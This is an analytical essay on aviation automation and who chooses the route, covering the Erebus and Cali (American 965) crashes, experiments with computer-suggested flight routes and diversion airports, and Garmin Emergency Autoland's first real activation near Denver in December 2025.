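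Mahon then accused the airline's witnesses of "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered the airline to pay costs. The Court of Appeal held that he had exceeded his terms of reference, according to *The Erebus disaster* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. On further appeal, the Privy Council in London accepted that Mahon was entitled to find that several airline officers had given false evidence, but it rejected his finding of a planned deception and upheld the decision to quash the costs order (LawLink, 2020). These rulings concerned his accusations and his procedure, not the cause of the crash.

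According to the airline, the waypoint in the Sound was a mistake, and moving it behind Erebus corrected the error. But the mistaken track was safer for an aircraft flying low. The approved route relied on altitude to keep aircraft clear of the mountain, while the pilots had come to rely on flying down the Sound. Whoever moved the waypoint restored the approved track without the altitude that had made it safe.

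### American 965: the last seven minutes

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, nearly two hours late. Cali's airport lies in a long north-south valley with mountains up to 14,000 feet on both sides. The captain had landed there thirteen times, but the first officer, who was flying the aircraft, had never been there. The controller had no radar.

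According to the *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, the captain called Cali at 21:34:40 from 63 miles out. The controller cleared the flight to the Cali beacon, south of the airport, and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon about 33 miles north of it. He meant them to fly via Tulua. The captain read this back as "cleared direct to Cali", the controller agreed, and at 21:35:28 the captain told the first officer he had entered it. That "direct to" entry removed Tulua from the map display, although their approach was about to begin there.

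At 21:36:31 the controller asked whether they could land on runway 19. The crew had prepared to land on the same strip from the opposite direction, as runway 01, which meant flying past the airport and turning back. Runway 19 allowed a straight-in approach. Earlier in the descent the captain had been concerned that the delay would cut into the cabin crew's rest before their next duty. He and the first officer agreed to the change in four seconds, though the first officer warned that they would "have to scramble to get down". They had to lose height faster, find and study a new chart and reprogram the FMS. They never loaded the runway 19 approach, and investigators found the runway 01 approach still in the computer's memory.

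At 21:37:29 the captain asked if they could fly direct to Rozo and then fly the Rozo arrival. Rozo is a beacon just short of the runway, but the Rozo arrival starts at Tulua, so he was asking to go to the end of the route and then fly it from the beginning. The controller said "affirmative", but later told investigators that the crew's requests had made little sense to him. He said he would have told Spanish-speaking pilots so, but he lacked the English to question an airline captain.

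At about this time the aircraft passed Tulua without the crew realising it. One of the pilots then typed R into the FMS, though investigators could not establish which one. R was Rozo's identifier on the approach chart, but the Colombian government had also given it to Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá about 130 miles from Cali that transmitted on the same frequency. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied both the charts and the database, could not store two beacons in one country under the same identifier. It gave R to Romeo because Bogotá was the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name, so pilots could call up Rozo only by typing all four letters. Typing R brought up a list of twelve beacons, nearest first, with Romeo at the top and Rozo not included.

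The pilot selected the first entry and executed it. When investigators repeated the steps in a simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the edge of the map to the east-northeast before they pressed the execute key, so the confirmation step showed where the aircraft would go. American required the other pilot to check and approve such a change, but the cockpit recording contains no sign that he did. The aircraft turned left out of the valley and flew east for about a minute, still descending.

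At 21:38:49 the first officer asked, "Where are we?" The crew switched the autopilot from the stored route to a selected heading and began turning right. At 21:39:30 the first officer proposed going back to Tulua, but the captain wanted to continue. At 21:40:40 the captain still could not find Tulua in the FMS. Tulua was behind them, and the display did not show beacons behind the aircraft unless a pilot asked for them. Sixteen seconds later the captain suggested going direct to Rozo, though the direct line from their position crossed a mountain ridge.

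The ground proximity warning sounded at 21:41:15. The first officer applied full power and raised the nose, but the speedbrakes, wing panels he had extended to steepen the descent, stayed out. The recording ended thirteen seconds after the warning, as the aircraft struck trees at about 8,900 feet, near the top of the ridge. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

An initial performance study estimated that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and might have cleared the ridge. If they had also controlled the nose angle perfectly, it could have been 300 feet higher. However, the FAA's account of the accident, *American Airlines Flight 965, N651AA*, says that tests could not determine whether the aircraft would have missed the ridge.

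### The Colombian findings

Aeronautica Civil issued eighteen findings. Among them, the crew did not know that R in the computer was a different beacon from R on the chart, the descent was continuous from 23,000 feet until the crash, and the controller had followed the rules and did not contribute to the accident. It gave four probable causes:

1. The crew did not adequately plan or carry out the approach to runway 19, and made inadequate use of the automation.
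2. They did not abandon the approach, despite many signs that they should.
3. They lost track of their height, the terrain and the positions of the important radio beacons.
4. They did not go back to basic radio navigation when the FMS became confusing and took up too much of their attention.

It added four contributing factors:

1. The crew were trying to save time.
2. They left the speedbrakes out during the escape manoeuvre.
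3. The FMS dropped the intermediate waypoints from the display after a "direct to" command.
4. The FMS used different names from those on the published charts.

All four probable causes are things the crew did or failed to do, and the equipment appears only among the contributing factors. That ranking is fair for the descent, because the crew could have avoided the crash by levelling off or climbing at any time in the two minutes after the wrong turn. It is less fair for the turn itself, because the crew had no reason to suspect the letter on their chart, and even the investigators called choosing the first beacon on the list a logical assumption.

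Better training might not have helped. More than 95 per cent of American Airlines pilots had attended a course that used a 1992 accident near Kathmandu, in which a Thai Airways crew kept working on their FMS until they hit a mountain. The Cali crew had probably attended it too. Their flight plan also carried a printed warning about critical terrain during the descent. The investigators concluded that pilots who have lost track of their position cannot be expected to realise it. This makes advice to switch off a confusing computer hard to follow when it is needed.

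### Whether the computer chose badly

People, not a computer, chose the route that led to the Erebus crash. They chose each position of the waypoint and typed it into the ground computer, and the crew typed it again on the aircraft. The navigation system then followed the route they had entered to within about three miles. Under the first question of the test for a premature handover, then, the system did not decide where to go.

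Cali is a closer case, because the FMS put the options in order. It sorted the beacons by distance, without assessing which one suited an approach to Cali, and Romeo came first. Many people treat the first item on a list as a suggestion, so they could argue that the machine recommended Romeo. But people in the industry had written the naming rule that gave Romeo the letter R, and a pilot picked the beacon and pressed the key. Even if the list counts as a recommendation, this was at most management by consent, and nobody checked the pilot's choice.

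The better criticism of the machine is that its display did not show the pilots the evidence against their route. After the "direct to" entry, it showed a line to Cali but no longer marked Tulua, and it did not show the mountains. The crew would have had to find that evidence on paper charts, at night, while preparing a new approach. Boeing had already developed a software change that kept skipped waypoints on the display, but American's aircraft did not have it.

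Taking route choice away from the computer would not have prevented either accident, because the computer had little authority to choose the route. Giving it a larger role might even have helped at Cali. The FMS stored the positions of both the airport and the Romeo beacon, but its designers had given it no check to flag a mid-approach turn towards a beacon 130 miles away.

### What changed afterwards

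After Erebus, Chippindale recommended that someone independently check every entry in an airline's flight-planning computer as soon as it was made. This would catch a mistyped digit but would not have caught the deliberate change of 28 November unless the checker had also asked who needed to know about it.

The Cali investigators made 22 recommendations, and US accident investigators added 17. Some of the resulting measures dealt with selecting the route, while others warned of the consequences of a bad one or helped the crew escape them:

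| Measure | What it addresses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telling pilots where chart and database names differ | Selecting the waypoint | The FAA sent airlines a bulletin |
| Matching names, and one worldwide database standard | Selecting the waypoint | Investigators recommended both |
| Keeping skipped waypoints on the map | Noticing what a new route has removed | Boeing had a software change; investigators asked the FAA to require it where necessary |
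| Coloured terrain on charts | Noticing high ground near the route | Jeppesen had begun this before the crash and had not reached the Cali charts |
| Terrain warning that looks ahead | Warning of a collision | The FAA made it compulsory for US airliners |
| Automatic retraction of speedbrakes | Escaping a collision | Investigators wanted it on new types and a study for existing ones |

The bulletin had gone out by September 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crew's Confusion Is Cited in Colombian Plane Crash*. It relied on pilots to remember which names differed. The FAA ordered no changes to the 757 because it attributed the accident almost entirely to crew error and saw no design flaw.

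The compulsory measure was the newer terrain warning system. The older equipment on both aircraft measured the distance to the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. The newer systems compare the aircraft's position and track with a stored map of the terrain and can sound an alarm much earlier. The FAA credits them with a significant worldwide fall in crashes of this kind, known as controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground.

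These systems work whatever caused the bad route, whether a moved waypoint, a shared letter or a misread chart, so they are a more dependable defence than a list of confusing names. But they respond only to terrain and obstacles. A crew following the wrong route over flat country at a safe height would hear no alarm.

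## An experiment with computer-suggested flight routes

At Cali, a pilot picked the first entry on a list that the computer had sorted by distance. A program that proposes a complete route gives its user much more to accept or refuse. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather, and varied how much of the planning the computer did. The pilot always made the final choice, so the experiment tested management by consent at the strategic level.

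### Three tools and four problems

The researchers built a program called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, which ran on a desktop computer with two screens. One screen had a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or as forecast for an hour later. The other listed each leg of the route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel remaining and distance. All the pilots had these displays, but each group of ten had a different way of producing a new route:

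- **Drawing tool:** The pilot clicked on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in the altitudes, times and fuel.
- **Request tool:** The pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer then found the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic tool:** The computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the problem appeared, with the limits set to no turbulence and no rain. The pilot could still draw routes or request others.

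The request tool and the automatic tool are both at step 4 of the ten-step scale, where the computer recommends one option. They differ in whether the pilot has to ask for the recommendation, but the scale doesn't include that distinction.

The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning his tool, then worked through the same four problems in the same order while thinking aloud. The researchers told those with the automatic tool that they could accept its suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

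The table gives the number of pilots out of ten. "Compared directions" means a pilot worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, for example north and south of a storm.

| Problem | What the pilots did | Drawing tool | Request tool | Automatic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| | Compared directions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
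| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Took a slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Compared directions | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Compared directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| | Compared directions | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Where the computer's route was sound

On the flight from Portland, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route. The storms reached 37,000 feet and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so it had to go round. All 30 pilots went north. Eighteen of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took the one it found, which turned towards the destination close to the edge of the storm. Two of the ten pilots with the drawing tool chose that route, and six stayed further north. If the tools had made no difference, a gap this large would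 have arisen by chance less than four times in a thousand.

Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single waypoint, DPR. A pilot drawing a northern route had to zoom in there and decide whether to carry on north of the forecast storm or turn south towards the destination along a leg that ran close to it. Making that choice led pilots to look at the narrow gap between the leg and the storm, and to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One talked about what he would do "if the system moved further north".

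Pilots who received a finished route had no such choice to make. Most looked at it on the national map and saw that its total time and fuel were better than the original plan's. Half of those with the automatic tool never displayed the airways from which they could have built an alternative. The route did avoid the storm and save fuel, so the pilots were not careless, but nothing in their task directed them to the leg where the forecast mattered most.

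The researchers had predicted in general terms that a suggestion might make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast. They had not expected this to happen in this problem, and admitted that as designers they had overlooked the same thing as the pilots who used the automatic tool. They considered all the northern routes reasonable, so the computer's influence did no harm here. It also helped with fuel, because two of the pilots who drew their own routes left the original track later than they should have.

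The Oakland problem showed the benefits of the computer's search more clearly. Pilots could go north or south of another line of storms. The southern storm looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots with the drawing tool went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the ten had never opened the wind display. Drawing a route leg by leg had made pilots look closely at a storm in the first problem, but here it did not make them look at the wind.

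Only three of the ten pilots with the request tool looked at the winds either, yet nine of them went north, which the winds made the better route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report of the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes a program that searched for the shortest route within the pilot's limits. The program used the winds to calculate altitudes, times and fuel, but apparently not to choose which way to go around the storm. The two ways were nearly equal in length, so it was partly luck that the program suggested the better one.

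### The route between two storms

The researchers chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because they knew the program would handle it badly. Using real weather data, they set up a problem with thunderstorms scattered over a large area, some reaching 43,000 feet. The program treated the forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it found an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms in Texas, where summer storms are notoriously changeable. The two storms could easily have merged and blocked the route.

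If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the same program produced a much better route to the west. The stricter limits therefore led to the more dangerous suggestion. Under them, the program rejected a route for a little forecast turbulence but accepted a gap between severe storms if the forecast showed it clear. This is an example of brittleness caused less by missing information than by what the system could take into account. The program had the positions of both storms but could not allow for them moving differently from the forecast.

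One pilot with the drawing tool took the eastern route, compared with three with the request tool and four with the automatic tool. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out routes in more than one direction, against five with the drawing tool and three with the request tool. At least three of the four who accepted the automatic suggestion must therefore have worked out an alternative first. This contradicts the obvious explanation that pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking.

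Several of the pilots made a mistake in comparing the routes. They produced a western route, opened the turbulence display and found moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They rejected the route for that reason alone, saw no other option, and went back to the computer's suggested eastern route, which had been on the screen from the start. They did not check that route for faults in the same way, or at least did not mention what might happen if the storms on either side of it moved. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

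Asking pilots to consider an alternative might therefore not be enough, because these pilots had considered one. Layton and colleagues objected to "overreliance" as an explanation for similar reasons. The word describes the outcome without identifying where the pilots' reasoning failed, so it doesn't help anyone redesigning the tool.

The one pilot who drew the eastern route himself shows that planning leg by leg has its own dangers. At Pueblo, and again at the next waypoint, he compared the next possible waypoints and chose the one further from a storm. These choices took him east before he had compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He was also looking at the forecast for the start of his flight when he needed the current weather, so he avoided storms near Pueblo that hadn't formed yet. He too said later that the western route was clearly better.

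The flight to New Orleans had a single storm, near Dallas, and two reasonable ways round it. The northern route was shorter, but the storm was moving slowly that way, and pilots normally pass a thunderstorm on the upwind side. The southern route used 368 pounds (167 kg) more fuel, about 2 per cent, and took three minutes longer. Ten of the 30 pilots went south for extra safety, seventeen went north, and three stayed on the original track, above the storm. Pilots with the automatic tool went north slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With so few options, most pilots could see the choice for themselves, and they disagreed mainly about how much fuel the extra distance from the storm was worth.

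### How much ten pilots per tool can show

Smith and colleagues state in their summary that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, a figure based on four pilots against one. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, gives a two-sided probability of about 0.3 that a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the tools were equally good. The difference would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only if at least seven of the ten pilots with the automatic tool had taken the eastern route. The San Antonio result is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence that a finished route changes pilots' choices comes mainly from the Portland problem, where the effect was large but every choice was acceptable.

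The experiment also provides little evidence that an unrequested suggestion is worse than a requested one. The request and automatic groups made the same choices on the Portland flight and differed by one pilot on the San Antonio flight. They differed more in how much they explored. Final routes differed most clearly between pilots who had to build a route and those who could get a finished one.

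Everyone worked through the problems in the same order, so practice may also have affected the results. Among pilots with the automatic tool, the number who compared directions rose from none to four and then to nine. They may have responded to harder weather, become quicker with the drawing function, or become more wary of the suggestions. The explanations of the pilots' reasoning depend on what they said aloud, and a pilot can worry about a forecast without mentioning it.

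A real flight would have had a second pilot, a dispatcher and a weather radar, any of which could have revealed that the gap was closing. A crew heading towards it would usually have time to turn away. The eastern route therefore counts, under the third question of the test for a premature handover, as a mistake that people could still notice and reverse.

Removing the computer's suggestions would not have solved the problem either. Two of the pilots drawing their own routes to San Antonio made six attempts each. One pilot with the drawing tool went all the way round the eastern side of the storms, using 24 per cent more fuel than the western route would have. That is several times the fuel penalty for going the wrong way round the storms on the Oakland flight.

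### The same problems given to dispatchers

Dispatchers are more likely than pilots to use a route-planning program every day. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. The researchers wanted to know when computer-generated plans improved or worsened dispatchers' planning, and how well dispatchers recognised that a flight needed a new plan.

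Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, analysed the results from the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. A suggestion that appeared early, while people were still working out the problem themselves, could change how they understood the situation and judged the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly push them towards a poor decision. Designers often rely on a human who makes the final decision to catch a brittle program's mistakes, but that safeguard is weaker if the program has already influenced the person's view of the problem.

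During a trial at Alaska Airlines, however, dispatchers accepted only about a third of the routes proposed by Flyways, the program the airline later adopted, according to Fortune (2021). They refused some because they were uncomfortable with the weather on the new route, a concern that pilots with the automatic tool seldom raised. But a dispatcher who declines a fuel-saving route usually has a workable plan already, whereas the original routes in the experiment ran into thunderstorms, so pilots who refused a suggestion had to find another way round. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the dispatchers refused the right suggestions.

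### Advice for designers

Layton and colleagues didn't conclude that computers should stop suggesting routes. They also rejected the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved, since the pilot who drew the eastern route himself had been fully involved. They wanted the computer to search through the many possible routes without settling the question too early, and made several proposals:

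- Show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that the person has to look at the evidence to choose between them.
- Let the person hide or dim airways that exceed a chosen limit, such as light turbulence, and then draw a route through the rest.
- Warn when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or don't suggest such a route at all.
- Make it very obvious whether the weather on the screen is current or forecast.
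- Have a second person review the plan, for example by letting the crew see routes that a dispatcher proposes.
- Keep the drawing function, because competent people weigh fuel against safety differently.

The researchers did not test these changes, and they recognised that people offered several routes may consider only those on the screen and miss a better one. A warning also has to allow for uncertainty in the forecast. A warning system that used the same forecast in the same way as the San Antonio search could also classify the eastern route as safe.

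### A similar comparison in 2024

Thirty years later, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared four versions of a program that helps pilots choose an airport when they can't land at their destination. They described the earlier flight-planning experiment as the closest to their own. Thirty-two professional pilots took part, eight for each version:

- **Plain table:** The program listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance.
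- **Recommendations:** It also ranked the airports and marked up to three once an emergency had begun.
- **Continuous hints:** It highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommended one.
- **Both:** It gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand, not from machine learning. In the most revealing problem, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The program recommended Hanover, a plausible choice with good ground transport to Hamburg. But many other flights bound for Hamburg would also be heading there, and the program had no information about traffic at all, whereas in 1994 it was a forecast that was uncertain. When a power cut closed Hamburg in reality, Hanover ran out of room.

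The researchers counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic. One of the eight with the plain table did so, compared with six of the eight who had recommendations, four with hints and three with both. The difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant (p = 0.02 on a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and about 0.04 on a two-sided one). Six times as many pilots made the mistake with recommendations as with the plain table, but that ratio is very uncertain because the groups were small (95 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The increases with hints and with both were not significant.

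This is stronger evidence of harm than the San Antonio result. The pilots chose as they did even though Zhang and colleagues had told them that the program considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think more widely. The airline's preferences, which pilots could ask for, don't explain the result, because Hanover and Berlin were both on the airline's list, and seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Berlin.

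The hints point to a problem with the 1994 proposal to dim unsuitable airways, because a display can steer people towards an option without recommending it. The program highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots judged the wetness harmless, but many still found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

The recommendations had little effect when the choice was more obvious. On the New Orleans flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, the nearest airport, including seven of the eight who had only the plain table. Each pilot worked alone in a simulator, without the colleague who would normally share the decision, so the experiment could not show how often a second pilot would have mentioned the traffic at Hanover.

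Three of the eight pilots with recommendations ignored them at first and thought through the Hamburg problem independently. Two of the eight considered traffic, and both were among these three. Some participants suggested that the program withhold its recommendation until the pilot had made a decision. One said that captains should do the same with their first officers, who will probably just agree if the captain names a favourite airport first.

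## An emergency system that picks the airport

In the flight-planning experiments, pilots could reject the computer's suggestion and choose for themselves. Garmin designed Emergency Autoland for flights on which nobody aboard can do that. Once active, it selects an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, traces the idea to a Learjet crash in October 1999 that killed the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not respond to controllers for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota. US regulators first certified Garmin's Autoland in May 2020, on a single-engine Piper. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it.

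### From activation to the runway

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways for the system to activate:

- A pilot or passenger presses a button.
- The aircraft flies erratically, the system steadies it, and the pilot then fails to respond to a check.
- An automatic emergency descent brings the aircraft down, typically after a loss of cabin pressure, and the pilot then fails to respond.

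On the King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, the emergency descent levels off at 15,000 feet. Twin & Turbine (2023) reported after a demonstration flight that Autoland activates if the system records no pilot interaction within a minute, so the system treats an unresponsive pilot as incapacitated.

To choose an airport, the system scores runways. Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency autoland system*, a Garmin patent, describe a procedure along these lines, though the certified software may differ in detail:

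1. Divide the fuel on board by the rate at which the engines burn it, to find how long the aircraft can keep flying.
2. List the airports within range, and discard those without a hard runway or a suitable GPS approach.
3. Give each remaining runway a merit M between −1 and 1 on each of several attributes, such as length, width, wind, visibility, travel time and whether the airport has a control tower. A negative merit means that the attribute is outside its limits.
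4. Multiply each merit by a weight K, and add up the results.
5. If any merit is negative, subtract the sum of all the weights as a penalty.
6. Choose the runway with the highest total.

Here is an example with three invented runways and only three attributes, whose weights add up to 10:

| Runway | Weather (K = 5) | Travel time (K = 3) | Length (K = 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 4.7 |
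| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 7.0 |
| C | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 + 3.0 + 2.0 − 10 = −5.5 |

The system picks B, although A and C are both closer. Because of the penalty, a runway scores below zero whenever something is out of limits, and never otherwise. The aircraft will therefore go to a runway like C only if there is nothing better.

The aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights, according to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*. Piper, for example, wanted at least 5,000 feet of runway for its M600 and would accept 4,500 if there was no other choice. Garmin's engineers tuned the scoring until their test pilots agreed with its choices. As with an airline's cost index, people settled the trade-offs long before the flight, and a passenger who presses the button can't change them.

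The system then builds a route to the start of the approach. In the patent's version, it adds waypoints about 1,000 feet above the highest terrain or obstacle. It penalises routes that pass within roughly 5 to 15 miles of severe weather and rules out those within about 2 to 4 miles. The 1994 planning program had no such margin for forecast errors. If weather blocks every route, the system relaxes its limits until it finds one. It can change the destination until the final approach begins.

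Meanwhile the system sets the transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency or "guard" frequency. Twenty-five seconds after activation, a synthetic voice announces "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and the time to landing. The cockpit screens replace most of the instruments with a map, the remaining flying time and short videos for passengers. A passenger can talk to controllers by pressing a microphone icon.

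A pilot can take back control by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke. According to *Hands off*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, the screen then explains how to turn Autoland back on, in case a frightened passenger pressed the button by accident.

The system lacks some information that a pilot would want. The FAA's list of what is missing includes other aircraft, notices of closed or shortened runways, and people or equipment on the runway. The system will not follow a controller's instructions, and it may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight until the signal returns.

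### The landing near Denver

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1.43 p.m., with two pilots and no passengers. It rapidly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically, in a statement printed in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

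The synthetic voice told the tower to expect a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway and told another pilot to hold because the airport was closed. The aircraft flew a wide circle to the south-east, lined up and landed at 2.19 p.m. The two people aboard got out by themselves, and nobody needed medical treatment, AOPA reported.

The voice had also wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation". AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* repeated this as fact before adding a correction. heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* originally said the pilot had lost consciousness, then corrected this and added that there had been two pilots. Buffalo River blamed the system's automated messages for the error. It said the pilots had "consciously elected" to leave Autoland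 on while monitoring it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

Independent evidence supports part of the operator's account. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told AIN that he heard someone on the guard frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say that they had lost cabin pressure, so at least one pilot was conscious during the flight. But only the operator has explained why the pilots left the system on, and it had an interest in presenting their decision as careful. The Air Current reported in its analysis that the pilots had not spoken publicly.

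It is unclear exactly what triggered Autoland. The operator said both systems engaged when the cabin pressure fell too low, but according to the FAA, a loss of pressure starts only the descent, and Autoland follows if the pilot does not respond to a check. If the King Air's equipment worked that way, two conscious pilots either missed the check or noticed it and did not respond. They may have been busy with their masks and checklists, or they may already have decided to let the machine fly.

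The flight also provides little evidence of how well the system chooses between airports when the planned one is a poor option. Niles writes in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)* that the King Air was already on its way to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan. If so, the system chose the same destination the crew had chosen before take-off, though it still had to find a safe way down through cloud and ice over mountains.

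AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, was still gathering information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to press text reproduced in *La prima volta dell'autoland*, although AvBrief's headline reports that it had launched a probe. Neither agency appears to have published findings since.

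*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still counted only one recorded real-world activation in mid-October 2026. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, so most of the evidence comes from testing. Garmin had made about 800 automatic landings by the time it announced the system in 2019.

### The wrong message and the all-or-nothing switch

The false radio report probably did no harm that day. Controllers who believe that nobody can fly an aircraft will clear everything out of its way, which is a safe mistake. But they had to close an airport because of the report, and they had no reason to offer the crew help that only a pilot able to fly could use. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, although one of its pilots had been talking on the emergency frequency.

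The crew could do little to correct the message. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying in the area, recorded one of them saying that they could communicate only on the guard frequency. Another voice replied that they could not switch "unless you cancel the Autoland". To choose their own frequency, they would have had to fly the approach themselves. Buffalo River listed this "binary (all-or-nothing) function" among its reasons for leaving the system on, along with cloud, ice, mountains and the unknown cause of the pressure loss.

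Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that one of the biggest worries behind this design was frantic passengers interfering with the controls. The company gave less thought to what a conscious pilot might want. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event.

Controllers also have to know what such an aircraft will do. The UK Civil Aviation Authority addressed its safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) to aerodromes and controllers as well as pilots. But the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, complains in *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) that the people who manage air traffic are still not well informed about these systems.

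### With no pilot, and with two

The case for handing over the whole choice is strongest when the only pilot has collapsed, because the alternative is an untrained passenger or an aircraft that flies on until it runs out of fuel. The goal is also fixed, since everybody aboard wants to land soon and safely, and nobody is weighing fuel costs against missed connections. The system also chooses from a list of airports. According to Franklin (2021) in *Emergency Autoland*, written for Europe's aviation safety agency, most candidates are within 200 nautical miles, and each must have a published GPS approach. Ranking a few dozen known runways is a much narrower problem than finding a route across Texas between moving storms.

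Taken literally, the working test for a premature handover would still classify the handover to Autoland as premature in the emergency Garmin built it for. Suppose a lone pilot faints and the system heads for a runway that closed that morning. The system chose the destination, it could not know about the closure, and no passenger is likely to notice. All three of the test's conditions are met, yet the passengers would be worse off without the system. The test therefore needs to compare the system with whoever would otherwise choose the destination, and to allow for cases like this one, where there may be no one else to choose.

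People on the ground can also make up for some of the information the system lacks. They can't redirect the aircraft, but its broadcasts give them time to move other traffic and send a maintenance crew off the runway. They can do much less if the runway itself is dug up.

Autoland is harder to justify when the crew is healthy. Garmin persuaded regulators to certify it to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners, arguing that losing the pilot already makes a good outcome unlikely. Straub would not say which requirements they had relaxed. Suppose, for illustration, that one activation in 100 ended in a crash. Passengers without a pilot would still be far more likely to survive with Autoland than without it. But if two healthy pilots would crash in only one such emergency in 10,000, using Autoland instead would multiply the risk by a hundred.

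The King Air's flight manual therefore limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate it too, and US rules let a captain deviate from any rule to the extent an emergency requires. A crew that has just lost cabin pressure also has reason to doubt its judgement, because lack of oxygen impairs people's thinking before they notice it. The Denver pilots' decision was defensible for these reasons, not because it turned out well.

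The pilots could veto the system by pressing one button to take back control of the aircraft. This was management by exception, and the veto's value depended on the pilots knowing when to use it. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt. A pilot who sees a vehicle on the runway has to disconnect the system and do that by hand within seconds, but The Air Current found that this limitation is missing from the manual's supplement on Autoland. If the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, even if nobody had told them what to watch for.

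### Diversion systems for airliners

Airliners have been able to land themselves in very low visibility for decades, but people choose the airport. Automatic landing requires suitable equipment at the airport and duplicate or triplicate systems on board. Airbus also automated the emergency descent, a feature it described as standard on the A350-1000 (Airbus, 2018). The system brings the aircraft down to breathable air but leaves the choice of destination to the crew.

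NASA researchers tried a planner that left the decision with the pilots. In the version Kurklu (2011) presented, the program ranked runways from lowest to highest risk and listed the significant risks of each. A pilot selected a runway to see the route to it, then told the program to execute the choice. In one demonstration, the aircraft had difficulty turning right, so the route followed a gentle curve with a 40-mile radius.

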